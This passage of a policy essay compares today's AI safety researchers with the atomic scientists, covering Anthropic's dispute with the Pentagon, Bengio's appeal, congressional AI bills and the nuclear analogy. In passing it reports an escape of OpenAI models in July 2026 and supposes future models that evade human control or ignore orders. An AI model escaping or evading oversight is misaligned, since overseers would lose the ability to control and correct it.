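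Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." They criticized their employer in public while still working for it, which the Scientific Panel had asked its staff in October 1945 not to do.

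Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks researchers who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), a letter of October 8, 2026 to the researchers he had trained, he wrote that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He granted that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of preparing the next model for release. Rotblat could not have made such an appeal when he left Los Alamos, because he had to leave in silence.

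Bengio's plan also depends on governments. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. In September he told the UN Security Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, then joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Bengio is looking for allies in science ministries and at the United Nations, whereas Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks looked to the national security establishment.

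### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, rather than its researchers, provided the main test of bargaining with a defense customer. The company was a willing supplier. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

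Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept that wording. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these details from the appeals court's opinion.

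Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either prohibited use, so the dispute was mainly over who would decide. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not drop on its own, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a say over lawful operations.

The government did much more than end the contract. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information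 officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The government had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Interim ruling | March 26: for Anthropic | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: set the designation aside | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
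| Main reason | "Unlawful retaliation" on a "slim" record | The Secretary had ample support for finding a risk and stayed within his authority |

In April the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during the United States' war with Iran, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The 180 days ran out in early September, about three weeks before the court issued its main ruling. A company that relies on the courts to protect its terms can therefore lose its customer before it gets a final answer.

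The Pentagon had a reasonable point about control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group sympathetic to Trump, argued that the military faces uncertainty in its operations if an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work, and I. I. Rabi had made a similar point in Oppenheimer's defense.

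At the May hearing, two of the three appeals judges used an argument that AI safety researchers often make. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested that the designation could be justified by this unpredictability together with the government's distrust of the supplier. But other companies' models are unpredictable too, so only the distrust set Anthropic apart. Researchers hope that evidence of unpredictability will make officials more cautious about AI, but in this case it helped officials get rid of a supplier that had asked for limits.

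Researchers also took part, separately from Anthropic. In late February several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their employers to refuse the terms that Anthropic was refusing. OpenAI nevertheless announced an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, though it said the agreement also protected against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March more than thirty OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their own names supporting Anthropic. Employees of rival companies had worked together, but the Pentagon could still find another supplier within hours.

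Congress could settle the underlying question. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict autonomous killing without human authorization, bar the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It would also narrow the disputed clause, because a use that Congress had forbidden would no longer be a "lawful use." The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

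On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, Anthropic has kept its two prohibitions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. It has won in the San Francisco court, but the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude stands.

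The dispute is less relevant to the alliance that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Anthropic wanted to restrict how the Pentagon used its product, and an official who resented that might still welcome a request to help stop a dangerous project.

### The lessons they draw from the atomic scientists

The commission and Wright cite the Manhattan Project as a model of how the state can win a technological race. They draw less on the scientists who argued about what to do with the bomb, many of whom had warned that the American lead would be short.

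Aschenbrenner does cite one of the atomic scientists, Leo Szilard. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi, against Fermi's instincts, not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists had mistakenly ruled graphite out and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner concludes that AI laboratories should keep their key discoveries from China. But Szilard also blamed secrecy among the Allies' scientists for delaying the bomb. He had wanted scientists to withhold results from Germany while sharing them freely with each other, and Aschenbrenner's story supports only the withholding.

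Hendrycks and colleagues draw a lesson from Arthur Compton, who told Oppenheimer that the highest acceptable risk of a bomb test igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. A 10 percent risk of losing control of AI would be about 33,000 times as high. They place the conversation after Germany's defeat, but Compton dated it to 1942, when the Allies still feared that Germany was ahead. The earlier date helps their argument because it shows that Compton was prepared to lose a race to avoid a catastrophe. He wrote in his memoirs that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The three-in-a-million figure is weaker evidence because it comes from an interview he gave in 1959. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, remembered that they had shown ignition to be impossible.

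Hendrycks and colleagues base the rest of their strategy on the Cold War after 1949, when two armed rivals deterred each other. They mention the Baruch Plan only in passing, as a precedent for an international AI laboratory, an idea that has interested policymakers less than a national project.

Bengio takes the Baruch Plan more seriously. In his October letter he recalled Baruch's speech to the United Nations and wrote that the plan was "undone by a race that neither side would step out of first." This fairly describes the quarrel over who should make the first concession, but it omits that Stalin was very unlikely to accept any version of the plan. Bengio concludes that individuals should step out of the race without waiting for their companies or governments. He still admires the scale of the Manhattan Project. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he said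 he would develop safe AI "like a Manhattan project," but one that served the whole world and was not geared to war.

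## Whether the atomic precedent applies to AI

A researcher who copies the atomic scientists' tactics assumes that the circumstances they worked in also hold for AI, but several do not. Some of the differences help campaigners, some help advisers, and a few hurt both.

### Ownership and evidence of danger

In 1945 the Army owned the bombs, the plants and the secrets, so an adviser who persuaded the Secretary of War had persuaded the official in charge of them. The leading AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the Manhattan Project and has no comparable role in the race to AGI. A researcher who briefs the Pentagon is therefore talking to a customer, which can punish a supplier, as Anthropic found, but does not decide what the supplier trains next.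 The closest counterparts to Groves and Stimson are company executives, whom a company researcher can advise without going to Washington.

Private ownership also makes it harder to slow AI development. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Slowing AI might cause one, so an official who took a researcher's advice to slow down would have to face investors as well as generals. Tooze also wrote in the *Financial Times* that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for regulation, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their market position. Some of that suspicion probably falls on their employees too, whereas nobody suspected the Met Lab's chemists of having a financial stake in plutonium.

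The bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, proved that the atomic bomb worked. AI researchers who warn of a loss of control have only disputed forecasts and smaller incidents, such as the reported escape of OpenAI models in July 2026. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, acknowledges that AI has had no Hiroshima. But she thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved believed they could not stop the spread, and governments took more than a decade to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

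Hiroshima showed what one bomb could do to a city, but the arms race the atomic campaigners wanted to prevent was still a forecast. AI has had no comparable event, which probably hurts campaigners more than advisers, because an adviser can take a few officials through technical evidence that a public audience would not follow. Still, campaigners can evidently get attention without a catastrophe. In September 2026, the month Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

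### Agreement, scarce skills and free speech

Most of the bomb project's scientists agreed that other countries could build the bomb and that no defense would stop it. They argued about how soon other countries would build it and about politics, whereas AI researchers disagree about the danger itself. Hubinger takes the risk of extinction within a decade seriously, while critics whom Röhrlich quotes see "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk comparable to nuclear weapons. In a public hearing, opponents of regulation can quote the skeptics. In private, officials can choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear, and nobody outside will know. In 1949 the government's official advisers unanimously opposed a crash program, but Strauss and McMahon found Teller and Lawrence, who supported one. Disagreement is therefore likely to hurt private advising more than public campaigning.

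*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency." They did as a group in the autumn of 1945, when the project needed to keep its staff, but individuals had much less influence, since the program went on after Rotblat left. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds some of the same motives among today's AI developers and thinks superintelligence is extremely likely to be built if it is feasible.

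AI researchers are scarce too, but their bargaining power may not last. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that AI already has much lower barriers to entry than nuclear weapons, because people can begin developing it on personal computers. If AI systems take over AI research, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, human researchers will lose their bargaining power just when a loss of control becomes most likely. Whichever strategy researchers choose, they therefore have reason to act soon and in large numbers, as the 1,100 employees did in July.

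The change that most favors today's campaigners is their greater freedom to speak. The atomic scientists could say nothing in public during the war, and afterwards they risked prison for revealing technical facts. Hubinger and Benton criticized Anthropic while working there. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen compares private ownership of scientific ideas to the Army's secrecy, because both keep decisions away from the public. The comparison is partly fair, but the restricted data rule makes a discovery secret wherever it occurs, which a company cannot do. In 1944 scientists could only advise in private, so a researcher who accepts a security clearance today gives up a freedom that most Met Lab scientists would have wanted.

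Independence is harder to achieve. Matias's *Strange Stability*, a discussion of Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, describes Cold War experts who advised the government, campaigned for arms control and worked privately for weapons makers. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became famous for a 1968 article against an antimissile system. By Wilson's account, their first draft had supported the system, *Scientific American* steered them to the opposite conclusion, and both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. A researcher who owns stock in an AI company has a similar conflict of interest whether advising the Pentagon or testifying before Congress, but is more likely to be asked about it in Congress.

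### The law under discussion

In October 1945 Congress had a bill before it, the President wanted it passed quickly, and hardly anyone wanted to keep the wartime arrangements. AI legislation has moved fast in 2026 but has not reached that point. In June Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that their draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, though they still planned to override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

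In early December, Congress had three serious AI bills before it, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. It also says that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which has the strictest licensing of the three, would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described Trump as opposed to regulation.

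The new bills give campaigners something specific to work on, which helped the atomic scientists greatly. But this Congress ends in early January, and any bill it does not pass will have to start again. There is also less pressure to pass a law than in 1946, when the Army would otherwise have gone on running plants that were losing their staff. If there is no law in 2027, AI companies can carry on, subject to whatever the administration asks of them.

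Working on domestic law may also take attention from diplomacy. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The atomic scientists put domestic law first, which left them unprepared for Baruch.

### Loosening control or imposing it

In the autumn of 1945 the atomic scientists were mostly trying to restrain a state monopoly that already existed. AI researchers who support the new bills have a harder task, because they want Congress to give the government a legal power it does not yet have. One senator's hold was enough to stall the War Department's bill, whereas a licensing bill has to get through committees, both houses and the President. Delay also helped the atomic scientists by giving them time to organize, but it now hurts the AI researchers' campaign because AI companies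 can use the time to train more powerful models.

The atomic campaigners accepted government ownership of the plants and did not object to state control as such. According to Inkstick, a scientific movement for world government control over nuclear energy began even before the first bomb test. The campaigners failed to impose that control, but their failure is too pessimistic a guide to the prospects of the present bills, because Stalin could refuse international control, while no foreign government can veto an American licensing law. It is a better guide to the prospects of the international regulator that Bengio and Hinton want.

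The 1946 dispute over patents is a closer match. It was the one major fight over the Atomic Energy Act in which Congress took something from private owners, and the winning side could argue that taxpayers had paid for the field. AI companies can answer that their own investors paid for the models. Researchers who ask for licensing are therefore likely to face stronger opposition from business than the atomic scientists did, including from their own employers.

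Advisers who propose licensing AI have an advantage over the atomic scientists. In 1945 the scientists wanted officials to give up a weapon or a monopoly, whereas licensing would give officials more authority, which they are more likely to welcome. The risk is that officials will use that authority for something else, such as keeping American methods from China while AI development continues at full speed.

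The request for control can also extend to research itself. Mark and Scher consider two policies sound: government approval before a company trains or releases a model, and classification of sensitive AI research. They do not say that either should come first. One of them works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence. Their precedent for classification is the Atomic Energy Act, including its restricted data rule, which the atomic campaigners had seen as a defeat.

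American courts would make such a rule hard to copy. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat classification of private research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think approval of models is easier to defend in court but administratively slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. The total is 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments, so they want Congress to waive much of the procedure. The AEC had an easier start because it inherited working plants and their staff, while an AI regulator would have to hire people who could evaluate models, probably in competition with the companies it regulates.

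Some of what AI researchers want would loosen control over information. One House bill that Saxena describes would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. This resembles the atomic scientists' demand that the Army release facts the public needed, except that the government would force companies to disclose them. The atomic scientists had a good argument for openness but lost most of it after the Canadian spy scare, so supporters of the AI bill have reason to settle its disclosure rules before a similar scare.

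### Two views of the analogy

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable with the Future of Life Institute on what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age, and described it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Sophia Hatz has reviewed research that draws such lessons. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists. She found 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and made recommendations. They cover four subjects: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

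Many critics dismiss the atomic analogy because AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop. Hatz replies that researchers mostly use the analogy in ways that do not require a close resemblance. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. They also use it to identify what may fail. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, concluded from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that rivals would stay close behind even a well-guarded AI project, leaving it little time for safety work at the end. The analogy also makes radical proposals respectable, because governments once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium. Differences between the two technologies can be informative too. Scholars who examined an "IAEA for AI" learned that inspectors would find software much harder to track than uranium, and some turned to controls on computer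 chips instead.

The best reply to Hatz is that an analogy can raise useful questions and still be a poor basis for predictions. The atomic scientists' experience can be used to predict how officials will treat an AI researcher only if the causes are similar. Her selection of works also favors the analogy, because she left out those that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and these probably include some by its critics. She does acknowledge other scholars' warnings that history offers only one case, which can't be rerun.

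Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are pushing AI policy in the wrong direction. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. In her view, examining them shows that the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. On command, she compares the President, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with company heads who decide to release models that might harm millions. Unlike the harm from a launch, the harm from a model comes later and indirectly, when people misuse it. She grants that the analogy helps in one way, by showing the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

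Others have objected more directly to a new Manhattan Project. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* warns of a "Manhattan Trap," in which a race provokes China, makes a loss of control more likely and endangers the democracy it was meant to defend. The original race also had a weak basis, since Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, after his experts estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

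These are good reasons not to model AI development on the Manhattan Project, but the scientists' experience still provides evidence about how officials treat unwelcome advice. Gibbons's comparison of company heads with the President is useful partly because the two cases differ, which also illustrates Hatz's point. The comparison may already need updating if, as Hashim and colleagues say, the administration is in effect approving releases.

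### A researcher with two invitations

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has test results suggesting that the next generation of models could evade human control. Defense officials who plan to use those models invite her to brief them in private, and a congressional committee invites her to testify in public in favor of creating a civilian regulator. The percentages below are rough judgments, because the atomic cases are few and involved many of the same people.

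| Her choice | Likely result, judging by the atomic scientists | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief defense officials | They tighten security and testing but do not delay a model they want | About 65 percent | Within a year they delay or give up such a model because of her briefing, with no new law, scandal or technical failure forcing them |
| Testify for the regulator | She changes details of a bill that has powerful support but cannot save one that lacks it | About 70 percent | Congress creates the regulator over the opposition of the President and the main committee chairs, or a sympathetic chair ignores the scientists' specific requests |
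| Testify, and the bill becomes law | Defense agencies get a formal role, and more of the evidence stays secret than she wanted | About 75 percent | The law gives them no role and makes the regulator's evaluations public by default |

The first prediction rests on the decisions to use the atomic bomb without a prior demonstration and to develop the hydrogen bomb. Both times, officials heard good arguments for restraint and went ahead. Eisenhower's change of policy on nuclear testing is the main exception. Confidence in the prediction should not be much higher than 65 percent, because the hydrogen bomb was meant to do what its owners wanted, while an AI system might ignore orders. That would make it a bad weapon, so officers have their own reasons to worry about control. However, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that treating AI as a national security matter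 weakens established limits on acceptable risk, and that military safety standards can influence civilian ones. Officials might accept an AI researcher's evidence and still settle for a lower standard than she would.

The predictions about testimony come mainly from 1946, when the scientists got Vandenberg's amendment narrowed with Truman's support but lost on secrecy. They are little help in judging whether a bill will pass, because the atomic scientists never had to persuade Congress to regulate a rich private industry.

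A researcher might both testify for the regulator and accept classified briefings, in which case the order matters. Bethe's public dissent in 1950 did not stop him from advising Eisenhower later, whereas Oppenheimer and Conant, already in official posts, kept quiet when asked. Testifying first therefore seems to rule out fewer options than accepting classified briefings first. This is a weak inference, because Bethe had skills the government badly needed. The inference would be wrong if defense officials stopped meeting researchers who had testified for the regulator.
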